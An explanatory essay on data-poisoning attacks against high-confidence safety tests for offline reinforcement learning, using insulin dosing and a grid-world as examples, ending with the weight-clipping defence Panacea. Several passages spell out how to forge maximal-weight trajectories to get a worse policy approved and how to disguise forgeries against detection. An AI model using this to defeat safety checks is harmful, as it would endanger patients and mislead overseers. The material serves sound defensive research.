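# Can high-confidence safety tests for reinforcement learning be certified against data poisoning?

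## What is a high-confidence safety test, and what does it assume about its data?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act in a sequence of situations. Researchers have proposed it for tasks where a bad decision does harm, such as drug dosing. A high-confidence safety test is a statistical check on whether a new decision rule is worse than the old one, made before the new rule is used. It estimates how well the new rule would do from records that the old rule produced, and approves the new rule only if a deliberately pessimistic version of that estimate at least matches the old rule's performance. The test has a mathematical limit on the chance of approving a worse rule, typically 5% or 1%.

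The limit assumes that the records are genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas found that adding a single fabricated record to the data can be enough to make the test accept a worse rule. To their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks on this kind of algorithm before. To see why the test fails, we need to know what it computes and which steps depend on the records being genuine.

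### Insulin dosing as a reinforcement learning problem

A person with type 1 diabetes does not make enough insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and has to inject it. Before every meal comes a decision about the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which does damage over the long term. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, coma and even death. Many patients leave the arithmetic to a bolus calculator, a small program in an insulin pump or a phone. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), worked with a simple one:

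dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

Each person needs their own CR and CF settings, and a small change in them can cause harm. For one simulated adult, CR = 10 with CF = 12.5 is close to the best setting, while CR = 8.5 with CF = 10 causes frequent hypoglycaemia.

In reinforcement learning, the state is the condition of the patient's body at a given moment, though the calculator receives only a glucose reading. The action is the dose. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward scores what happens next. In the simulation, the reward subtracts points every minute in proportion to the squared distance between blood glucose and 108 mg/dL, and it subtracts twice as many for a reading below that target as for an equally distant reading above it.

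Each day is one episode. A trajectory is the ordered record of an episode's states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Because the rewards have known limits, we can rescale returns so that the worst possible day scores 0 and the best possible day scores 1. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, the average return it would get over an endless run of days.

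The standard way to find a good policy is trial and error, but here an error can cause a hypoglycaemic episode. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed set of logged data. The policy in use, which produced the log, is the behaviour policy πb, and its proposed replacement is the evaluation policy πe. The data need some variety, because if the patient had used the same pair of settings every day, the log would contain no information about any other pair.

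Returns also vary widely from day to day with the size and timing of meals, so a short log can make a bad policy look good. Thomas and colleagues ran an ordinary algorithm, which picked the policy with the highest estimated return, 200 times on the simulated patient. With small amounts of data, it often picked a policy that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The same algorithm with a safety constraint never did so, and with roughly 180 days of data it always found a change it could make. Both were demonstrations in a simulator, and the researchers did not intend either for direct clinical use.

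### The guarantee

The constraint grew out of work on online advertising as much as on medicine. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform using data that another produced. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower bound on an advertising policy's performance before any customer encountered it. A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), turned the bound into an algorithm for deciding whether to replace the policy in use.

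The general framework came two years later, when Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea to other kinds of machine learning and named the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The 2019 paper on insulin is the published version, in *Science*. The user of a Seldonian algorithm chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, on which anything above zero is unacceptable, and a limit δ on the probability of ending up there. The designer then has to build an algorithm a that, for the random data set D, satisfies Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. If undesirable behaviour means doing worse than the policy in use, so that g is the shortfall J(πb) − J(π), this becomes the guarantee that Ozisik and Thomas attack:

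Pr(J(a(D)) ≥ J(πb)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the policy that the algorithm outputs when it runs on D, and the data are the only source of randomness. The guarantee is therefore about repeated runs of the algorithm. If one collected a fresh log for each run, at most a fraction δ of the runs would return a policy worse than πb. This does not imply that any particular approved policy has a 95% chance of being at least as good as πb.

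The guarantee concerns an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce some terrible days. A user concerned about such days can choose a return that accounts for them, as the insulin experiment did with a second return that scored only low blood sugar. An algorithm that always outputs πb also meets the guarantee but is useless, so in practice it matters how often a safe algorithm improves on πb.

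Later researchers have kept the framework largely as it was. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same sequence of steps to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing solution trained by a third-party algorithm.

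### From log to verdict

The algorithm of 2015 goes through four steps.

1. Divide the log into two parts. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories in the first part and the rest in the second.
2. Search the first part, by any method at all, for a single promising policy, the candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
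4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least J(πb). Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

Steps 3 and 4 are the safety test. The data is split to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose the search considered two policies and tested both on the full log. Each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability up to δ, so the probability of at least one wrong approval can reach 2δ. A real search considers thousands of policies and would almost certainly find one whose performance the log overstates by chance. Testing the candidate on data that the search didn't use avoids this selection bias.

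An alternative works for short lists. The insulin experiment fixed 27 candidates in advance and tested all of them on the same data. To make up for the number of candidates, it lowered each test's error probability from 0.05 to 0.05/28, or about 0.0018 (own arithmetic).

A poor search therefore doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, which depends only on the test. When its candidates fail, the patient stays on the old settings. To waste fewer attempts, the 2015 algorithm uses the first part of the log to predict which candidates are likely to pass and gives those priority.

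The test also needs a value for J(πb), which Ozisik and Thomas assume for simplicity is known. In practice, the user can supply a conservative value, such as a high-confidence upper bound on the old policy's performance.

### Estimating one policy from another policy's records

Step 3 has to estimate how πe would have done from days on which πb made the decisions. The standard tool is importance sampling (IS). Write p_e(H) and p_b(H) for the probabilities that the two policies produce the trajectory H, and g(H) for its return. (Ozisik and Thomas reuse the letter g in this way; the measure of undesirable behaviour plays no further part.) Then, summing over all possible trajectories,

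J(πe) = Σ p_e(H) · g(H) = Σ p_b(H) · [p_e(H) / p_b(H)] · g(H)

The second step multiplies and divides by p_b(H), which leaves the value unchanged but makes the right-hand side an average over trajectories from πb, the kind the log contains. The ratio in brackets, called the importance weight, scales each return. It is above 1 for a day that πe is more likely to produce than πb, and near 0 for a day that πe is much less likely to produce.

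At first sight nobody could compute that ratio, because the probability of a whole day depends on how the patient's body reacts, and no one knows those probabilities. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, his dissertation, writes out why this does not matter. The probability of a trajectory is a long product: the chance of the first state, then at each step the chance of the action under the policy, the chance of the reward, and the chance of the next state. Everything except the action probabilities belongs to the environment and is identical under both policies, so it cancels. What remains is

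w(H) = ∏ₜ πe(Aₜ | Sₜ) / πb(Aₜ | Sₜ)

with one factor for each action Aₜ in state Sₜ. The IS estimate is the plain average of weight times return over the n trajectories:

IS = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · g(Hᵢ)

By the derivation above, each term has expected value J(πe). Their average has the same expected value, so IS is an unbiased estimator of J(πe).

As an example with invented figures, suppose the calculator chooses once a day between a smaller and a larger dose. The policy in use picks the larger dose with probability 0.1, and the candidate would pick it with probability 0.5. The average return is 0.35 on days with the smaller dose and 0.85 on days with the larger dose. So J(πb) = 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.4, and the candidate's true value is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.6.

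The analyst does not know the second number and has only a test set of 1,500 days under πb. About 150 of those days used the larger dose, and each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The other 1,350 each get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the averages in the log match their expected values, the IS estimate is (150 × 5 × 0.85 + 1,350 × (0.5/0.9) × 0.35) / 1,500 = 0.6, with about 70% of the total coming from the tenth of the days that used the larger dose.

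With longer episodes this unevenness becomes extreme, because the weights multiply from step to step. In his dissertation, Thomas evaluated a policy for a gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves around a small board, using 500,000 trajectories from an agent that moved at random. The average weighted return was 0.900, correct to three decimals. Yet about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3, even though the true mean lies between 0 and 1. IS is right on average because a few enormous overestimates balance a great many underestimates. Even an unpoisoned log can therefore contain single records with a huge influence on the result, so an analyst cannot discard a record merely for having one.

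Weighted importance sampling (WIS) tames the large values by dividing by the sum of the weights rather than by n:

WIS = Σ wᵢ · g(Hᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of the observed returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and it varies much less from one log to the next than the IS estimate does. But it is biased. With a single trajectory the weight cancels and WIS equals that day's return, whose expected value is J(πb). In the insulin example, one day of data gives an expected WIS estimate of 0.4, where IS gives the correct 0.6. Two days give about 0.44 (own calculation). The bias shrinks as n grows. WIS divides by the sum of the weights where IS divides by n, and the average weight has an expected value of exactly 1, so with more data the average approaches 1 and WIS converges to the same answer as IS.

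### From an estimate to a lower bound

An estimate of 0.6 against a baseline of 0.4 sounds convincing, but it could be luck. The test therefore subtracts a safety margin, and the simplest comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality. If n independent values all lie between 0 and b and share the same expected value, then with probability at least 1 − δ that expected value is no smaller than

mean − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

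In the safety test, the values are the weighted returns, and b is the largest possible weighted return. Since no return exceeds 1, b equals the largest possible importance weight, i*. In the insulin example, b is 5, the weighted return of a larger-dose day with a perfect return of 1.

With n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and b = 5, the margin is 5 × √(2.996 / 3,000), or about 0.158. The lower bound is 0.6 − 0.158 = 0.442, which exceeds J(πb) = 0.4, so the candidate passes the test.

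Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens the margin only to 0.196, and the candidate still narrowly passes at 0.404. More data shrinks the margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many days. The range b has the largest effect. If the calculator had made three such choices a day, b would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and the margin almost 4, more than any return could offset. Reducing the margin to 0.158 again would then take 937,500 days (own calculations throughout).

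On a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues put the upper limit on a weighted return at about 10^9.4, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was only around 316. The sample mean was 0.191, but the Chernoff-Hoeffding lower bound on the mean was −5,831,000, which is valid but too low to be useful. They introduced a new inequality that caps every value at a threshold, which can only lower the mean, and it gave a bound of 0.154 on the same data.

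Other tools give tighter margins but are less rigorous. Student's t-test, which the insulin experiment used, assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is roughly right for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian. A test that applies the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality to WIS has a similar defect. All the WIS terms share one denominator, so they are not independent and the inequality's guarantee does not hold. Practitioners often prefer WIS anyway because it works better in practice and needs less data.

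### What the guarantee takes for granted

With plain IS and the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, the 5% limit is a theorem, but one with conditions.

- Every trajectory in the test data comes from running πb in the real environment, and the trajectories are independent of one another.
- The environment stays the same. If the patient's metabolism changes after the log ends, the guarantee is only approximate.
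- The analyst knows the probability with which πb chose each action, and πb gives some chance to every action that πe might take.
- The value of b really is an upper limit.
- Nobody used the test data to choose the candidate.

Some violations are harmless under IS. If πe can take an action that πb never takes, IS omits the returns that follow from it. Because returns are never negative, IS then underestimates J(πe) on average, which makes the test more conservative. WIS can overestimate J(πe) in the same situation. Thomas gives a two-outcome example in which the true value is 0.5 but WIS converges to 1, because the bad outcome never appears in the data.

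Tampering with the test data breaks the first condition. A fabricated trajectory is not a draw from πb, so the expected value of its weighted return is unrelated to J(πe), and the derivation of IS does not apply to it. Tampering usually breaks the last condition too, because an attacker who knows which candidate is up for approval can write records to suit it, which makes the test data depend on the candidate. Ozisik and Thomas assume the attacker knows everything that goes into the test: both policies, J(πb), the type of weight, the inequality, δ and the whole data set.

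The remaining conditions can still hold. The analyst computes the correct weight for whatever actions the fabricated record lists. If πb could have taken those actions and the return lies on the agreed scale, the weighted return is at most b. The defender can use this bound, because a known number of forged records, each with a known maximum, can shift an average by only a limited amount.

The effect of poisoning also depends on which part of the log the attacker can corrupt. Fabricated data in the first part, which is used to search for candidates, can steer the search towards bad ones, so the test has to reject more of them. But it does not raise the chance that a given bad candidate passes on clean test data, which is why Ozisik and Thomas concentrate on the test.

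### Poisoning, budgets and certificates

Data poisoning means adding, altering or removing training or test records to change an algorithm's output. An attacker can poison a safety test's data to lower the estimate for a good policy so that it fails, which prevents an improvement but leaves the patient no worse off than before. An attacker can also raise the estimate for a bad policy so that it passes, and only this second attack violates the guarantee.

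The word "attacker" also covers accidental errors. Ozisik and Thomas point to research on sepsis treatment whose training data came from doctors' handwritten notes in intensive care, where a record might have the wrong drug or the wrong patient's name. A test that withstands the worst k records an attacker could create also withstands k records corrupted by accident.

An attacker who can write the entire log can decide any test's result, so a claim of protection needs a poisoning budget, the maximum number of records the attacker may corrupt. Some authors state the budget as a number k and others as a fraction ε of the data. Converting between the two requires knowing whether the attacker adds records or replaces them. Adding 15 fabricated days to the 1,500 genuine ones gives 1,515 days and an ε just under 1%, while replacing 15 of the 1,500 gives an ε of exactly 1%. Replacement is the stronger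 attack at equal k, because the attacker also chooses which genuine days to remove. Ozisik and Thomas study addition and note that replacement reduces to it, since an attacker who has removed k trajectories only has to choose which k to add.

One way to support a defence against poisoning is to test it against known attacks and report that it held. Suppose the analyst in the insulin example has seen forged days with a perfect return of 1, and so discards every day with that return. An attacker can evade this filter by writing 0.99 instead. Success against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

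A certificate is a computable guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated budget. For the safety test, it would have roughly this form: if the candidate is worse than the policy in use, the probability that some corruption of at most k records gets it approved is at most δ. The ordinary guarantee is the special case k = 0. In the running example, an attacker might know the candidate, the formula and all 1,500 genuine days, and choose 15 forgeries accordingly. With a certificate for k = 15, even this attacker would get a policy with an expected return below 0.4 past the test at most 5% of the time.

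## How few fabricated trajectories does it take to defeat the test?

Ozisik and Thomas ran two versions of the safety test on 1,500 genuine trajectories and a candidate policy that was worse than the one in use. Both versions rejected the candidate. The researchers then added fabricated trajectories until each version approved it. The version based on ordinary importance sampling (IS) took 49, and the version based on weighted importance sampling (WIS) took one. The numbers were the same in two simulations with little in common, a toy maze and a model of a diabetic patient.

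### What the attacker writes

The attacker adds k fabricated trajectories to the test data and knows everything that goes into the test, so the best trajectory to fabricate is easy to find. Under both IS and WIS, a fabricated trajectory with a perfect return raises the lower bound more when its weight is larger, and for any given weight, a higher return is better for the attacker. The attacker therefore adds k copies of the trajectory with the largest possible weight and the largest possible return.

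The largest return is 1. To find the largest weight, i*, the attacker divides the candidate's probability of each action in each state by the old policy's, and picks the state and action with the highest ratio. If that ratio is above 1, the forged trajectory repeats the pair at every step. The weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so a best ratio of r over τ steps gives i* = r^τ, which grows exponentially with episode length. In the insulin example, i* is 5 with one choice a day and 125 with three, and would be almost ten million with ten.

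To illustrate an attack, that example needs a bad candidate. Suppose that for a different patient the larger dose often causes hypoglycaemia, so the average return is 0.175 on days with the larger dose and 0.425 on days with the smaller one. The policy in use still picks the larger dose a tenth of the time and is still worth 0.4. The candidate picks it half the time and is worth 0.3. On a clean log of 1,500 days, the IS estimate is about 0.3, and subtracting the safety margin of 0.158 gives a lower bound of 0.142, so the test rejects the candidate.

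The attacker forges days with the larger dose and perfect blood glucose. Each forged day adds 5 to the sum of weighted returns, while a genuine larger-dose day adds 0.875 on average. Fifteen forged days raise the lower bound only to 0.189. The candidate passes the test at 86 forged days, which make up 5.4% of the enlarged log (own calculations).

### Measuring the damage with α-security

Counting forgeries is one way to measure fragility, but the count depends on how bad the candidate is and on what the log happens to contain. Ozisik and Thomas wanted a measure that covers every log, and theirs works through the threshold. Take a candidate that is worse than the policy in use. The test is α-secure against k additions if, whichever k trajectories the attacker adds,

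Pr(the test approves πe on the poisoned data, with the threshold at J(πb) + α) < δ

A test is α-secure if it keeps its error limit under attack once its threshold is raised by α. The original test, which compares the lower bound with J(πb), is guaranteed to withstand the attack only if α is 0. If α is small, a small correction is enough. Every test is α-secure with α = ∞, since nothing can pass an infinite threshold, so tests have to be compared by the smallest α that works for each. Ozisik and Thomas call this the tight constant, α*.

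The definition also requires that the test keeps its limit δ on clean data. WIS combined with the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality does not meet that requirement, so Ozisik and Thomas define a weaker property to cover it, quasi-α-security:

Pr(approval on poisoned data, threshold J(πb) + α) ≤ Pr(approval on clean data, threshold J(πb))

This inequality, which does not include δ, requires only that, after the correction, the attacked test approves a bad policy no more often than the original test did on clean data. If the original test keeps its limit, α-security follows.

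A sufficient α is the most that any attack can raise the lower bound, on any log. With this α, whenever the lower bound from a poisoned log exceeds J(πb) + α, the bound from the same log without the forgeries would exceed J(πb). For a bad policy, that happens with probability below δ.

### Deriving the formula

Take n genuine trajectories with an average weighted return of m. Adding k forgeries, each with a weighted return of i*, moves the average from m to (n·m + k·i*)/(n + k), which is a rise of

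k/(n + k) · (i* − m)

The attacker also gets a small bonus. The test now counts n + k records instead of n, so it subtracts a smaller safety margin. With b = i*, the margin falls by

i* · ( √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) )

The total rise is greatest when m = 0, that is, when every genuine trajectory has a weighted return of zero. Setting m to 0 and adding the two parts gives the result for IS:

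α′ = i* · ( √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k/(n + k) )

Ozisik and Thomas write α′ rather than α* because the policy in use may never produce such a log. The exact worst case depends on which trajectories the environment allows, which nobody knows in advance. They therefore take the maximum over all conceivable logs, which can make α′ too large but never too small.

In the insulin example, with n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, one forgery gives an α′ of 0.0034 and fifteen give 0.050. Almost all of α′ comes from the term k/(n + k). Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.45 would therefore protect the test against fifteen forgeries, but the test would then reject the good candidate from the original version of the example, whose lower bound on a clean log was 0.442.

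With three choices a day, fifteen fabricated trajectories give an α′ of 1.26, and with ten choices, a single one gives about 6,600 (own calculations). No policy has an expected return above 1, so no policy deserves to pass a test with a threshold above 1. Such a test is secure only because it rejects almost every policy, good or bad. An anonymous conference reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked whether any α of 1 or more would be pointless. It is pointless as protection, but it still shows that an attacker may be able to make the worst possible policy look like the best one. Ozisik and Thomas interpret it this way and note that α′ is usually at least 1 for the standard tests.

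For WIS the result is

α′ = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k·i*/(i_min + k·i*)

where i_min is the smallest possible weight. The margin has no factor of i* here, since a WIS estimate always lies between 0 and 1. The last term is the forgeries' share of the total weight when the genuine records have as little weight as the formula allows. When i* is very large or i_min is close to zero, that share is practically 1 and a single forgery can take over the whole estimate. So α′ for WIS never goes much above 1, while α′ for IS has no such ceiling.

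For WIS on short episodes, α′ is far too large, not just "slightly loose" as Ozisik and Thomas expect. In the insulin example, where no day can have a weight below i_min = 0.556, the formula gives an α′ of 0.90 for one forgery because it treats 1,499 of the 1,500 genuine weights as zero. The genuine weights actually add up to at least 833, so one forgery can move the estimate by at most 0.006 (own calculation). The formula is more accurate for long episodes, where nearly all genuine weights are close to zero.

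### The two experiments

The toy maze is a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, and its only reward is 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner, discounted by the time it takes. Ozisik and Thomas ran the policy in use and the candidate 10,000 times each and estimated their values at 0.797 and 0.728.

The diabetes experiment used a Python version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, with one simulated adult. A policy is a pair of triangular probability distributions from which the program draws the bolus calculator's two settings, CR between 5 and 50 and CF between 1 and 31. Policies differ in where these distributions peak. Each episode is a single decision, in which the program draws the settings and then observes the return. The current policy had an expected return of about 0.218 and the candidate about 0.145. The attacker looks for the pair of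 settings with the highest ratio of joint probability under the candidate to joint probability under the current policy, and adds k copies of it with a return of 1. The importance weight can be large even in such a short episode, because the candidate may often draw settings that the current policy hardly ever draws.

*Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a poster by Ozisik and Thomas, adds that they picked the policies at random. In each domain, they created a log of 1,500 trajectories, added k fabricated ones, computed the lower bound and compared it with J(πb). They repeated this in 750 trials and tracked the average lower bound as k increased.

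With IS, the average lower bound crossed J(πb) at k = 49 in both domains, which is 3.2% of the 1,549 records. With WIS, it crossed at k = 1 in both. The bad candidate's pass rate jumped from around 0% of trials before the crossing to around 100% after it. The same paper proposes a repair called Panacea, which caps the weights.

The experiments cover only one pair of policies per domain, so it takes the formula for the lower bound to show that 49 is typical.

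### Why the answer was 49 both times

After k forgeries, the IS lower bound is

(n·m + k·i*)/(n + k) − i* · √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k))

If i* is huge, the genuine records' contribution n·m hardly matters, and neither does the threshold, which is below 1. What counts is whether the forgeries' contribution exceeds the margin. Both contain the factor i*, so it cancels, and the test breaks once

k/(n + k) > √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) )

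Besides k, this condition depends only on n and δ, not on the environment or the values of the two policies. Both experiments used n = 1,500. For δ = 0.05 and k = 48, the left side is 0.03101 and the right side is 0.03111, so the test holds. For k = 49, they are 0.03163 and 0.03110, so the test breaks. Ozisik and Thomas do not state which δ they used in the experiments. Of the two values they call typical, 0.05 gives exactly 49 and 0.01 would give 60, so they presumably used 0.05. The value of i* does not have to be extremely large either. With the policy values above, anything over about 145 in the diabetes simulation or about 170 in the grid-world gives 49 (own calculations).

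Squaring both sides turns the condition into k²/(n + k) > ln(1/δ)/2. When k is small compared with n, this means that the attacker needs roughly

k ≈ √( n · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

So the number of forgeries grows only with the square root of the number of genuine trajectories, and the fraction of the data that the attacker has to control gets smaller as the log gets longer. For δ = 0.05 and a very large i*, the exact condition gives these figures (own calculation):

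| Genuine trajectories | Forgeries needed | Share of the enlarged log |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% |
| 150,000 | 475 | 0.32% |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 0.10% |

A longer log dilutes a fixed number of forgeries, but it also shrinks the safety margin they have to overcome, in proportion to 1/√n. Although collecting more data is the standard remedy for an uncertain estimate, it makes this test easier to defeat for an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the records.

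Poisoning attacks on language models show a similar pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The mechanism is different, and the number stays about constant instead of growing with a square root. In both cases, though, stating the budget as a percentage makes an attack on a large data set look harder than it is.

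### Why 49 against 1 does not make IS safer

IS withstood 48 forgeries and WIS withstood none, but Ozisik and Thomas warn against choosing IS on that basis. They attribute WIS's result to its more accurate estimates of performance, which mean that a small change in the estimate is enough to produce the wrong conclusion.

On a clean log of 1,500 trajectories, the IS test's margin is about 0.032 times i*, so when i* is huge, the lower bound is an enormous negative number. In Ozisik and Thomas's grid-world plot, the axis for the average lower bound runs from about −10^29 to 3 × 10^29, although the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1. A perfect policy would have failed this test, just as the bad one did. The IS test withstood 48 fabricated trajectories because it was rejecting every policy, and with 49 or more it would have approved almost any policy.

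The WIS test at least worked on clean data. On a typical clean log in the diabetes simulation, its lower bound for the bad candidate was about 0.145 − 0.032 = 0.113, below the threshold of 0.218, and it would have approved a candidate worth 0.25 or more. A single fabricated trajectory with a weight of about 210 would have been enough to raise the bound to the threshold. In the grid-world, where the threshold is much higher, it would have taken a weight of about 880 (own calculations, which assume that the genuine weights add up to their expected total of 1,500).

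The insulin example shows how the two tests drift apart as the weights get larger. The table keeps the bad candidate at 0.3, the threshold at 0.4, n at 1,500 and δ at 0.05, and changes only the number of choices in a day. It assumes that averages in the genuine log match their expected values (own calculation):

| Choices per day | Largest weight i* | Forgeries to defeat IS | Forgeries to defeat WIS |
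|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 86 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 56 | 14 |
| 3 | 125 | 50 | 3 |
| 4 | 625 | 49 | 1 |

With one choice a day, both tests can distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and they are about equally hard to defeat. WIS is slightly easier to defeat, mainly because its lower bound starts nearer to the threshold, at 0.268 rather than 0.142. At four choices a day, the table matches the published numbers, 49 and 1, though it uses only the size of the log from the published experiments. The large weights cause the gap between the two tests and also make the IS test useless on clean data.

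For long episodes, however, α′ is far larger for IS than for WIS, which would suggest that WIS is more robust. Ozisik and Thomas also reject that conclusion, because α′ leaves out how much worse the candidate is and how accurately the test estimates it on clean data. They recommend a more modest use of α′, in which a practitioner choosing between two candidates might prefer the one with the lower value.

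### Is the worst case realistic?

A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper objected that it presents the attack as a stand-in for ordinary data problems without showing how much worse the attack is. If real errors never come close to the worst case, defending against it may be wasted effort.

Ozisik and Thomas answer that a test that withstands an attacker also withstands accidents, and that k does not have to be large. They suggest that forty-nine trajectories could be a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings, or the records from a self-driving car whose sensors stop working in severe weather. They also cite laboratory attacks on the cameras and sensors of self-driving cars, so they don't treat deliberate tampering as purely hypothetical.

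The logic is sound, but it does not show that 49 accidental errors would have the same effect as 49 forgeries, and in the insulin example they would not. Suppose a glucose sensor sticks at the target value, so that the pump records a perfect return whatever happened. If this adds 86 days to the log, with the doses in their usual proportions, the IS lower bound rises only from 0.142 to 0.184. It would take about 730 such days to get the bad candidate approved, compared with 86 days chosen by an attacker (own calculation). *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on other estimators in which random changes to the data caused very little error, while targeted changes of the same size caused a great deal.

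Two kinds of accident are more dangerous than the stuck sensor. One is an error that depends on the outcome. If the sensor fails only when glucose is very low, and records the target value instead, it turns the harmful larger-dose days into perfect ones. These errors are unintentional, but they all push in the direction an attacker would choose. The sensor would have to fail this way on 94 of the 150 larger-dose days in the log for the test to approve the candidate (own calculation).

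The other error is in the recorded action. A wrong drug name in a doctor's note changes the record's weight, which can go far above 1, whereas a wrong glucose reading changes its return, which cannot. If doctors almost never give the named drug and the candidate policy favours it, a note with this error about a patient who recovered is very close to the best record an attacker could forge. One such record may be enough to defeat the test when episodes are long and the test uses WIS.

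In evaluations on hospital data, a few records can decide the result even when nobody has tampered with them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used importance sampling to evaluate a sepsis treatment policy on a test set of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, because only those patients had received exactly the treatments the new policy would have chosen. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action, the number was 167. If the 25 had equal weights, one wrongly recorded death would shift a weighted estimate by 4% of the range between everyone dying and everyone surviving. The reviewer's objection is much weaker for data like these, because an ordinary error is not far from the worst case.

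Lobo and colleagues argue that a deliberate attacker with complete knowledge is plausible in healthcare, because developers often publish their models so that others can check them before anyone uses them.

Another reviewer suggested that an analyst might detect the forgeries by using a model of the environment to find trajectories that are inconsistent with the rest. Ozisik and Thomas reply in the paper that the analyst does not know how the environment behaves, so a forgery can look like a genuine rare event, and rare events are too important in reinforcement learning to throw away. They accept that knowledge of a particular domain might expose impossible trajectories.

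In the paper's own grid-world, anyone who knew the rules would delete the ideal forgery, because it repeats one state and one action for the whole episode and still gets a perfect return. A real agent needs at least four moves to cross the grid. The diabetes forgery is harder to dismiss because it consists of one pair of permitted settings and one very good day, although 49 identical copies would look strange.

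*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that flags the observations whose removal would change an estimate most, so that medical experts can check them. A single forgery with an enormous weight would top that list. Under WIS, however, an attacker can hide it by adding a second copy. With weights in the millions, either copy alone keeps the estimate near 1, so removing one changes almost nothing. Looking at the weights directly, as the 2018 sepsis paper advises, would still reveal both.

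An attacker who expects such checks can make the fabricated records less conspicuous, but then needs more of them. In the insulin example, getting the bad candidate approved takes 86 fabricated larger-dose days with a perfect return of 1, or 129 with a return of 0.7, which is good but not suspiciously so (own calculation).

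## How much protection does clipping the importance weights give?

A fabricated trajectory does damage mainly through its importance weight, which can be in the millions, while its return can't exceed 1. Panacea, the algorithm that Ozisik and Thomas propose, limits the weights by clipping them, which means lowering every weight above a cap c to c. Ozisik and Thomas credit clipping to a 2013 paper on computational advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues. Panacea adds a formula for calculating the cap from a poisoning budget.

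### From a budget to a cap

Besides the usual inputs, the user supplies k, an upper limit on the number of fabricated trajectories, and α, the most they are allowed to raise the lower bound. The algorithm then takes three steps.

1. Compute c from k, α, n and δ.
2. Compute the weight of every trajectory in the log, and replace any weight above c with c.
3. Run the safety test on the clipped log. For ordinary importance sampling (IS), c now takes the place of i* as the largest possible weight.

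Nobody has to know which trajectories are forged. For IS, the cap comes from the formula for α′ in the previous section, with c in place of i*. Write d for the small drop in the safety margin when the test counts n + k records instead of n:

d = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k))

c = α / ( d + k/(n + k) )

For n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and k = 49, the number of forgeries that defeated the unprotected IS test, d is 0.0005 and k/(n + k) is 0.0316. Setting α = 0.1 then gives a cap of c = 0.1/(0.0316 + 0.0005), or about 3.1 (own calculation). In general, c is roughly α divided by the forged share of the log.

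If α is so large that c exceeds i*, Panacea clips nothing and the test is as vulnerable to poisoning as it would be without clipping. If c is below the largest genuine weight, Panacea also clips genuine weights.

### What clipping does to an IS test

Clipping genuine records biases the IS estimate only downward, because returns are never negative and lowering a weight cannot raise the weighted return. The expected value of the clipped estimate is at most J(πe), so a valid lower bound on it is also a valid lower bound on J(πe). The new inequality that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced for the mountain-car task in 2015 relied on the same fact. Clipping also shrinks the margin, which is proportional to the largest possible value, now c.

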